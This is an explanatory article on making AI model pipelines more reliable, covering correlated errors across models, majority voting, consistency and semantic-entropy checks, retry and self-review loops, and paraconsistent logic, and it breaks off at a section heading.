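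Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes, counting a vote as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The gain from five versions was 44% of what independent failures would have given, which implies that five versions failing independently would have reached about 0.95. The 0.88 for one version looks high, given that only about 68% of the programs that survived the basic check passed every test. Averaging over problems may explain the gap, but the change from one version to five is safer to rely on.

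The table compares groups of five versions that share a model, language or prompt with groups that mix them.

| Group of five | Average reliability | Share of the independent gain |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.94 | 24% |
| Different models | 0.91 | 44% |
| One language | 0.92 | 37% |
| Different languages | 0.91 | 44% |
| One prompt | 0.90 | 42% |
| Different prompts | 0.91 | 44% |

Groups from one model scored higher, at 0.94, but gained less from voting. They scored higher because strong models passed the basic check more often and so supplied far more of the possible groups. If a strong model has ten programs that pass for a problem and a weak one has six, the strong model can form 252 different groups of five and the weak one only six. The average for single-model groups therefore mostly reflects strong models, whose programs were usually right before any vote. Mixed groups include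 more weak members. In the last column, which adjusts for these differences in quality, all twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with more programs of their own.

Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Changing the programming language helped a little. Python programs tended to fail on the same tests as other Python programs, perhaps because they use the same libraries.

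The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. The task was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, and these programs used overall quantities such as the grid's size without looking at how the values were arranged.

Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because their precise specifications leave little room for shared misreadings. But they did not test the largest models, and they dropped problems that most programs solved or most failed. The exact percentages may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

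### When models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger group of models with a different measure. Two good models agree on many questions simply because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the match rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

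When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or shared a basic architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%. A buyer who wants variety also can't assume that models with different names will fail differently. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

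Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because a well-written test includes wrong options that tempt people as well as models. Errors in the answer key can also inflate the agreement, since two models that both give the correct answer will appear to share a mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw a similar effect with rough numerical estimates. When they removed questions with implausible reference answers, the average correlation between different models' biases fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

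The programming study's finding that stronger models had *less* correlated failures is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because the two studies measured different things. In the programming study, Nogueira and colleagues counted how often models failed on the same tests, while Kim and colleagues counted how often two models gave the same answer when both failed. Two strong models can rarely fail together and still choose the same plausible wrong option when they do.

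Correlation between models can matter even when their outputs aren't combined by voting. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms with the same job description, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants received no interview from any firm. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor candidates, but correlation also makes an applicant whom one model misjudges less likely to get an interview through another.

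### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, which would have placed it fifth among the individual models. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

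The 15 models had an average accuracy of 0.746, and the vote did almost ten points better, but it lost to the best model. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote also lost partly because every model had an equal vote, including two that were right less than 60% of the time.

Giving each model an equal vote can select the less likely answer even when the models fail independently. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on a true-or-false question and says "true", while five models that are each right 60% of the time say "false". The first model's answer favours "true" by odds of 9 to 1. Each of the other answers favours "false" by 1.5 to 1, so together they favour it by 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1. "True" is more likely to be correct, but it loses the vote by five to one. If the five weaker models tend to make the same mistakes, their combined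 evidence for "false" is even weaker.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75^15, or 98.7%, of the questions, so the paper's inference that the group "knows" the answer is too strong.

Two of the questions that were hardest across all the models asked about a government resolution that the researchers had not included in the prompt. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Adding a sixteenth model would not have helped with these questions, but supplying the missing documents might have.

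### Choosing models that complement each other

If models failed independently, a developer limited to five calls should use the five most accurate models. Turkmen and colleagues prove this for true-or-false questions. When failures are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better choice.

Suppose three models are each wrong on the same ten questions out of 100. A majority vote is right on 90. Now keep one of the models and replace the other two with models that are wrong on 20 questions each. If no two of the three are ever wrong on the same question, the vote is right on all 100, even though the models' average accuracy has fallen from 90% to 83%.

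Turkmen and colleagues propose a way to find such groups. Using a set of questions with known answers, the software starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers reveal the most about the right answer beyond what the group's answers already reveal. They report that this beat the most accurate models on medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, with the same number of calls. Their method also combines the answers based on how often each pattern of answers goes with "true" or "false", rather than by a plain vote.

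In the programming study, results varied widely between pairs of models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, and groups of five versions from that pair achieved 69% of the gain expected if failures were independent. For one pair of weak models, voting among five versions was less reliable than a typical single version. Even the most reliable pair reached a reliability of only 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone.

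Fortuna and Bertalanič tried to find a mixture of models that would beat its best member. They tested all 56 possible groups of five models from a pool of eight on half of their questions, then measured the winning group on the other half. The group scored 83.2%, 22 points above its average member, but its strongest member scored 86.8% alone and beat the group in all ten repetitions. A developer who knows which model is best for a task should therefore compare any mixture with that model alone before paying for several models.

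### Where mixed models win

Mixtures of models do better when a pipeline can average their answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked five models with 7 or 8 billion weights for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The best model was off by a factor of about 63 on average, while the geometric mean of all five estimates was off by a factor of about 28. Models from Mistral and Meta tended to guess too high, while another, Marin, tended to guess too low.

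Mixing models also helps when nobody knows which one is best. The vote on Colombian law was worse than Gemini but better than 11 of the 15 models, so a firm would usually have done better with the vote than with a model chosen at random. In the 1986 experiment, where the versions were already good and of roughly similar quality, a vote of three removed about 94% of failures even though the versions' failures were correlated.

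### Diversifying a whole system

Developers can also vary the software that surrounds a model. Many online services run copies of the same program on several machines, with rules that keep the service correct as long as only a limited number of copies fail. A bug in code that all the copies share can make too many of them fail at once.

*PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) uses language models to write a different version of the code for each replica. It takes a working program and has several models rewrite its functions one at a time. It keeps a rewrite only if the code compiles, passes tests and behaves like the original. It also checks that the rewrite changes more than variable names and that the compiled program differs. In three replication programs, it could vary up to 65% of the code.

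Rewriting sometimes removed bugs as well. In a small trial, models rewrote three functions with known flaws, and all three flaws disappeared even though the models had not been told about them. One was an unpublished bug that let one replica impersonate another, so the models are very unlikely to have copied the fix from their training data.

However, different code can still fail on the same inputs, as the grid problem showed. Vogel and colleagues say it remains an open question whether different language models can write code with fully independent faults. Their checks measure how different the code looks and whether it behaves correctly in tests, but not how often two variants will fail together. Code that the models did not rewrite is also the same in every replica.

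For the most critical systems, testing may never show whether models fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. By the rule of three, showing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure, under conditions that match real use.

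## How can a pipeline catch a wrong answer without knowing the right one?

A majority vote discards a right answer that only a few of the samples give, and a running pipeline has no answer key to check against. It can, however, prompt a model with further questions whose answers must be consistent with the first. If they aren't, the pipeline can try again, call a different model or pass the case to a person.

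### Answers that have to fit together

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a sine program returns the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2. Tsong Chen and colleagues proposed this way of testing ordinary software in 1998 and called it metamorphic testing. Using column sums to detect errors in a matrix multiplication works on the same principle.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the idea to AI models whose answers people can't easily grade. It started with Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position without pawns or castling, turning the board by 90 degrees or mirroring it can't change who is winning, so if Leela's rating changes, at least one of the two ratings must be wrong. In 200,000 such positions, the rating shifted by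 more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

For language models, the simplest check is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. A model should give the same probability for "Will Cavendish bananas fall below half of world banana exports by 2035?" and "Will Cavendish bananas' share of world banana exports drop under 50% before 2035?" The pipeline can also reorder the options, for example by shuffling three suppliers' offers to see whether the model still chooses the same one.

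A statement and its negation provide another check. The probability that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they will hold half or fewer must add up to 100%. Fluri and colleagues also asked for quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. Finally, they tested Bayes' rule, which requires P(A | B) × P(B) to equal P(B | A) × P(A). The table shows how often two OpenAI models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

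| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The stronger model did much better on everything except Bayes' rule. Repeating the same question four times showed that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations.

Rewording checks also raise false alarms, because two sentences rarely mean exactly the same thing. The banana questions switch from "by 2035" to "before 2035", which a careful reader could take as different deadlines. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations of this kind from earlier research and ran about 560,000 tests with 36 of them. Three models failed 18% of the tests on average, and up to 80% for a single relation,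 according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The same article lists false positives among the method's main drawbacks, so a failed test should be investigated rather than treated as proof of an error.

### How bad is a contradiction?

If a model gives a statement a 50% probability and its negation 51%, the contradiction hardly matters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election and will buy a ticket on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

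Their actual measure assumes a market with logarithmic payoffs. If p is the probability of a statement and q the probability of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If a model gives a statement a probability of 50% and its negation 60%, this comes to about 0.010. For 89% and 1%, it comes to about 0.057. Both pairs add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but the second is the worse contradiction, because a model that gives the negation only 1% should have given the statement 99%.

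Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if its score was 0.01 or higher. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the rewording checks on questions from prediction markets.

Later models do better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of its models on two of them, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. But the result depends on how the software obtains the probability. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation, which should add up to 100%, missed that total by an average of 29 points when the software read them from the model's first token and 12 points when the model wrote them as numbers.

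### Probabilities that must add up

Harder checks ask for several probabilities that together imply another one. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and judges that the source is careful with probability 0.7. It gives a new report a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The report is then true with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

If the model answers 0.60 when asked directly about the report, its figures contradict each other.

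In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this test on seven current models, with a separate call for each probability. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Nearly all models passed when the prompt stated every number. They did worse when they had to judge a source's reliability themselves and then combine several linked claims.

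Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. Potash then reworded some of the questions to separate noise from lasting contradictions. The estimated lasting gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's was too small to distinguish from zero. Averaging several attempts would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but leave most of Gemini's.

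The gaps also helped identify inaccurate answers. In every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of at most 0.1. For the two most consistent models, this comparison rests on only two and four gaps above 0.5. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

There is no general rule for which of the two figures a pipeline should keep. When Gemini's figures differed widely, the calculated one was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. But for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error.

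### Consistent and still wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the rewording and negation checks perfectly. It also passes one of the checks that probabilities add up, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.5. Consistency is therefore useful evidence about a model optimized for accuracy, but it is a poor objective to optimize for.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. On questions from prediction markets, forecasters that violated the rule for conditional probabilities more often also had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles, so negation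 violations were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlations may only reflect that better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the model became more consistent on the rule they had used, but neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other rules reliably improved.

Fluri and colleagues had found a similar effect with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first, large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation checks but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewording checks.

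Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by using the reasoning behind the forecasts to revise them. For each question, one model writes related questions, such as its opposite, a full set of alternatives, and a chain of increasingly broad events. A GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search answers them all separately. A smaller model then reads the forecasts and the reasoning for each, and revises the forecasts. The researchers trained this model on past questions to be accurate, avoid contradictions and stay close to the original forecasts.

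The table compares this reviewer with simpler methods. It shows the change relative to the original forecasts, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Method | Brier score | Alternatives that fail to add up |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewer | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Replacement by consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model as reviewer | +4.0% | −100% |

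The untrained reviewer removed every contradiction and made the forecasts less accurate. Without the written reasoning, the trained reviewer's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Contradictions seem most useful as a reason to recheck the evidence.

Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced contradictions, although the training did not target them.

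### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Many questions have no convenient negation or set of alternatives. For these, a pipeline can ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. Comparing the wording would exaggerate the differences, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are the same answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much the answers differ in meaning.

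The method has three steps, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out in this form:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. A smaller language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose that, of ten answers about the year a bridge opened, six mean 1932, three mean 1930 and one means 1923. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The pipeline can hold back any answer whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

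Grouping can also go wrong. "March 1932" implies "1932", but not the other way round, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other puts them in different groups and counts them as disagreeing, where a person would see no disagreement.

Researchers usually judge such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy reached 0.88 for a Llama model with 3 billion weights on trivia questions, but only 0.74 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on medical ones. At 0.69, the detector gives the right answer the higher score in about three of every ten pairs.

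Detectors generally score lower in broader comparisons. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tested 17 detectors on ten models and eight sets of questions. Several had a median AUROC of about 0.65, including perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of a single answer. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for its own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals. The 0.82 comes from the detector's best run on its developers' own benchmark.

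In long answers, a model can also be quite confident when it builds on its own earlier mistake. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long texts by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another than on the first one in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones. A pipeline that checks a long report should therefore treat everything after a suspicious claim as suspect, even if the later claims look certain.

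### The same mistake every time

All of these checks miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time in every form. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary mistakes, which they call confabulations, and *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that they explicitly distinguish confabulations from confidently wrong answers.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for cases where the model answers a question wrongly under every rewording. If at least one rewording produces the right answer, it calls the mistake a semantic illusion. Comparing answers across rewordings can expose a semantic illusion, but it exposes this kind of confabulation only if the wrong answers differ.

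Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these repeated mistakes are. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of their mistakes.

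Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on mistakes that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on mistakes that stayed the same, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. When every sample agrees, the entropy is near zero, while right answers vary at least a little, so the mistake tends to score as the safer answer.

Classifiers that read the model's activations did better, at 0.69 to 0.86, but they also lost accuracy on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved them by feeding the answer to a second model and also reading that model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88.

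The second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. The large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is taken from a set that includes questions the Llama model answered correctly.

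### Run, test, try something else

Detecting a wrong answer is only useful if the pipeline can respond to it. In 1975, the British computer scientist Brian Randell described a structure for doing this, called a recovery block. The program saves its state, runs its main routine and checks the result with an acceptance test. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and runs an alternative routine. If every alternative also fails the test, the block reports a failure to the program that called it.

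The acceptance test is usually simpler than the task. To test a sorting routine, for example, a program can check that the output is in ascending order and has the same sum as the input. This catches many bugs, but it would accept 1 and 5 as the result of sorting 4 and 2. An acceptance test for a language model might run code the model wrote or add up the items on an invoice the model has read. The alternative could be a different model, a different prompt or an ordinary program. Many pipelines call the same model again, which loses the variety that Randell's design relied on.

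Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the test passes 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the test accepts 57 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 88% of accepted answers are right (57/65). If each retry has the same chances as the first attempt, the results for 100 questions are as follows.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | No answer |
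|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 8.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 77.0 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 83.9 | 11.8 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 87.7 | 12.3 | 0 |

Retries produce more answers, but the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 88%, so the number of wrong answers that reach the user rises from 8 to more than 12. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the pipeline may do better to stop after one or two attempts.

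A better test raises the share of accepted answers that are right. Before the test, 60% of answers are right, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. The test passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so passing it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. That gives about 7.1 to 1, which means 87.7% of accepted answers are right. If the test passed only 10% of wrong answers, the odds would be 14.25 to 1 and 93% of accepted answers would be right. Rejecting more wrong answers helps more here than passing more right ones, because a test that passed every right answer but still passed 20% of wrong ones would reach only 88.2%.

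Because real questions differ in difficulty, retries make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 25% of the time on the other half. The average is still 60%, and the first attempt still gives 57 right and 8 wrong accepted answers. But the rejected questions are mostly hard ones, so only 71% of the answers accepted on the second attempt are right. With unlimited retries, accuracy across all accepted answers falls to 80%. A pipeline should therefore report how many attempts an answer took, because an answer that passed on the fifth attempt is less likely to be right than one that passed on the first.

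Some failed questions are good candidates for a retry. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where each settled on its answer. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, the model had given the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2. If the probability is exactly 0.2, five new samples have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of including the correct concept at least once, but the acceptance test still has to recognise it.

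### Auditing the reasoning

When several attempts disagree, a pipeline can compare their reasoning instead of counting votes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built AgentAuditor to do this. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. At each branch, another model sees the shared steps before the split and a few steps from each side, then picks the side with the better argument.

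In one example, most agents agreed on a wrong answer to a question about sharing pizzas. One branch had mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another had added a person named Kate who was not in the question. Both mistakes are easy to overlook in a full solution but stand out when a model compares the steps side by side.

The researchers separated cases where the majority was right from cases where only a minority was. The table shows how often three methods ended with the right answer on GSM8K and on AMC, a set of harder competition problems.

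| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model judges complete solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

AgentAuditor also used 45% fewer tokens than the judge that read complete solutions. Part of its success comes from training. A model given the number of agents on each side tends to pick the more popular one, so Yang, Li and colleagues trained the auditor on examples in which popularity did not indicate which side was right.

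The overall gains were smaller than these figures suggest, because it is uncommon for only a minority of the agents to be right. Averaged over four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already scored above 92% on GSM8K, the gain was at most 0.7 points. If all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning, the tree has no useful branch and the auditor has little to compare.

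### When a model reviews its own work

A simpler pipeline shows a model its own answer and asks it to correct any mistakes, sometimes for several rounds. This forms a feedback loop, because each round can fix wrong answers but can also spoil right ones. Suppose a round fixes a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. If a is the accuracy before the round, the accuracy afterwards is

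a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Accuracy (a) stops changing when the number of spoiled answers equals the number of fixed ones, or ab = (1 − a)c, where b is the fraction of right answers spoiled and c is the fraction of wrong answers fixed. Solving for a gives a = c / (b + c). With c = 0.30 and b = 0.05, the limit is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%, whatever the model's starting accuracy.

| Review rounds | Weaker model | Stronger model |
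|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 86.9% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The same reviewer improves the weaker model's answers and harms the stronger one's, because the stronger model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. At 98% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a reviewer that fixes 30% of mistakes must spoil fewer than 0.6% of right answers to raise accuracy.

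The AgentAuditor experiment measured these rates for a related task, in which the reviewer chooses between existing solutions. On GSM8K, the judge that read complete solutions spoiled 10.4% of the right majority answers and fixed 6.7% of the wrong ones. By the formula, it would reduce accuracy whenever the majority was right more than 39% of the time. On AMC, the rates were 16.7% and 72.7%, and the break-even point was 81%. With AgentAuditor's own rates on GSM8K, the break-even point is 96%. These fix rates include only questions that at least one agent had answered correctly, so the real break-even points are lower. Because the rates differ between the two tests, a developer also can't assume that b and c measured on one task hold for another.

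Reviewing its own answer is probably harder for a model, since it has no competing solution to compare and often still holds the belief that caused the mistake. In the experiments on mid-answer correction, a model with 8 billion weights recovered from only about one in nine of the wrong conclusions it reached by itself. If c were 0.11 and b 0.05, the limit would be 69%. This calculation simplifies by holding both rates constant, but the first round is likely to fix the easiest mistakes, which would lower c in later rounds.

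A pipeline can protect right answers by reviewing only the answers that a detector flags. Suppose a consistency check flags 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, and the reviewer still fixes 30% of the wrong answers it sees and spoils 5% of the right ones. The pipeline then fixes 21% of all wrong answers (c = 0.21) and spoils 0.75% of all right ones (b = 0.0075). One round raises the stronger model's accuracy from 90% to 91.4%, whereas reviewing every answer would lower it to 88.5%.

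## Can a system reason from contradictory information without resolving it?

A consistency check can show that two statements conflict without showing which one is wrong. Suppose an agent's notes contain one report that a part is in stock and another that it isn't. The agent can pick a report, look for better evidence, or keep both and continue working. The last option is difficult because in ordinary logic a single contradiction makes every statement provable.

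### How one contradiction proves everything

Let A be "the part is in stock" and let B be any statement at all, such as "the customer has paid". Given both A and not-A, classical logic proves B in three steps:

1. A is true, by the first report.
2. "A or B" is therefore true, since one true half is enough.
3. Not-A is also true, by the second report. That rules out the first half of "A or B", so B must be true.

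The same steps prove that the customer has not paid. Logicians call this "explosion", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

If a database contains two conflicting stock reports, a theorem prover connected to it might derive an unrelated claim, such as that a customer has paid an invoice, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. A language model that reads the same reports won't draw that conclusion from them. Removing contradictions from the database helps only partly, because no general algorithm can find them all.

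### Working from consistent parts

One remedy keeps classical logic but applies it only to premises that are consistent with each other. In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed reasoning from maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent groups of premises that would become inconsistent if any other premise were added.

Suppose one report reads "the supplier is in Leeds and the part is in stock" and another reads "the part is not in stock and the price is £40". The reports can't both be true, so each forms a maximal consistent subset by itself.

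A permissive rule accepts whatever follows from at least one subset. It accepts α, β, not-β and γ, but not "α and γ", because no single subset contains both. A cautious rule accepts only what follows from every subset. It rejects both α and γ, even though nobody disputes either, and keeps weaker statements such as "α or γ".

The result depends on how the software divides the reports. If it stores α, β, not-β and γ as four separate premises, the maximal consistent subsets are {α, β, γ} and {α, not-β, γ}. Under the cautious rule, the software then accepts α and γ and leaves only the stock level open. Dividing reports into smaller premises therefore reduces how much a contradiction leaves open, but each unrelated contradiction doubles the number of subsets, so 20 of them produce more than a million.

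*Dialectic reasoning with inconsistent information* (Elvang-Gøransson, Krause and Fox, 2013) grades conclusions instead of just accepting or rejecting them. With the two undivided reports, β is only "plausible" because there is a consistent argument for not-β. The supplier's location is "probable" because nothing contradicts it directly, although the report it comes from is disputed. A fact from an undisputed source is "confirmed".

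A pipeline may also rank some sources as more reliable than others. The method in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024, an updated version of a 1992 paper) starts with the most reliable premise and adds the others in order, skipping any that would create a contradiction. If the ranking doesn't order two premises, the method tries every possible order and accepts only the conclusions that follow in all of them.

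This method can reinstate a premise that looked refuted. Suppose a shop is open on Sundays according to an old note, but closed on Sundays and without parking according to a more reliable web page. A still more reliable phone call then establishes that the shop has parking. The software rejects the whole web page because the call contradicts part of it, so it accepts the note again. If it had split the web page into two claims, it would have rejected only the one about parking, and the claim about Sunday closing would still have overruled the note.

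### Four values instead of two

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not prove every statement. The logician Nuel Belnap designed one in the 1970s for a computer that answers questions from a database. *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) explains that he expected the database to contain contradictions and gaps, and treated evidence for a statement separately from evidence against it.

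This gives every statement one of four values. It is *true* if the database has only evidence for it, *false* if it has only evidence against it, *both* if it has each kind, and *neither* if it has none. The values combine as follows:

- "Not X" swaps the evidence for and against X.
- "X and Y" has evidence for it if X and Y both do, and evidence against it if either does.
- "X or Y" has evidence for it if either does, and evidence against it if both do.

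Some combinations look odd. For example, "X and Y" is *false* when X is *both* and Y is *neither*, because there is evidence against X and none for Y. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) lists this case in its table of values and confirms the underlying algebra with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

A conclusion follows if there is evidence for it whenever there is evidence for all the premises. This blocks the third step of the explosion argument, which infers B from "A or B" and not-A, because evidence against A no longer rules A out. If A is *both* and B is *false*, there is evidence for "A or B" (because of A) and for not-A, but none for B.

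Belnap's logic derives α, γ and their conjunction from the two supplier reports, and gives β the value *both*. The table compares the methods, with each report treated as one premise.

| Conclusion | Cautious | Permissive | Belnap | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α or γ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| α | no | yes | yes | yes |
| α and γ | no | no | yes | yes |
| β | no | yes | yes | yes |
| β and not-β | no | no | yes | yes |
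| Any unrelated statement | no | no | no | yes |

Deriving "β and not-β" records that the sources disagree. It doesn't require anyone to believe that a part is both in stock and out of stock. Some philosophers do believe that certain contradictions are true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a separate thesis.

Belnap's logic also loses a useful inference. A technician who knows that pump 1 or pump 2 has failed, and that pump 1 has not, concludes that pump 2 has. This step made explosion possible, so the logic forbids it even when the evidence about pump 1 is consistent. Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, allow the step provisionally. If a contradiction about pump 1 turns up later, the program withdraws its conclusion about pump 2.

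### A language model as the source of truth values

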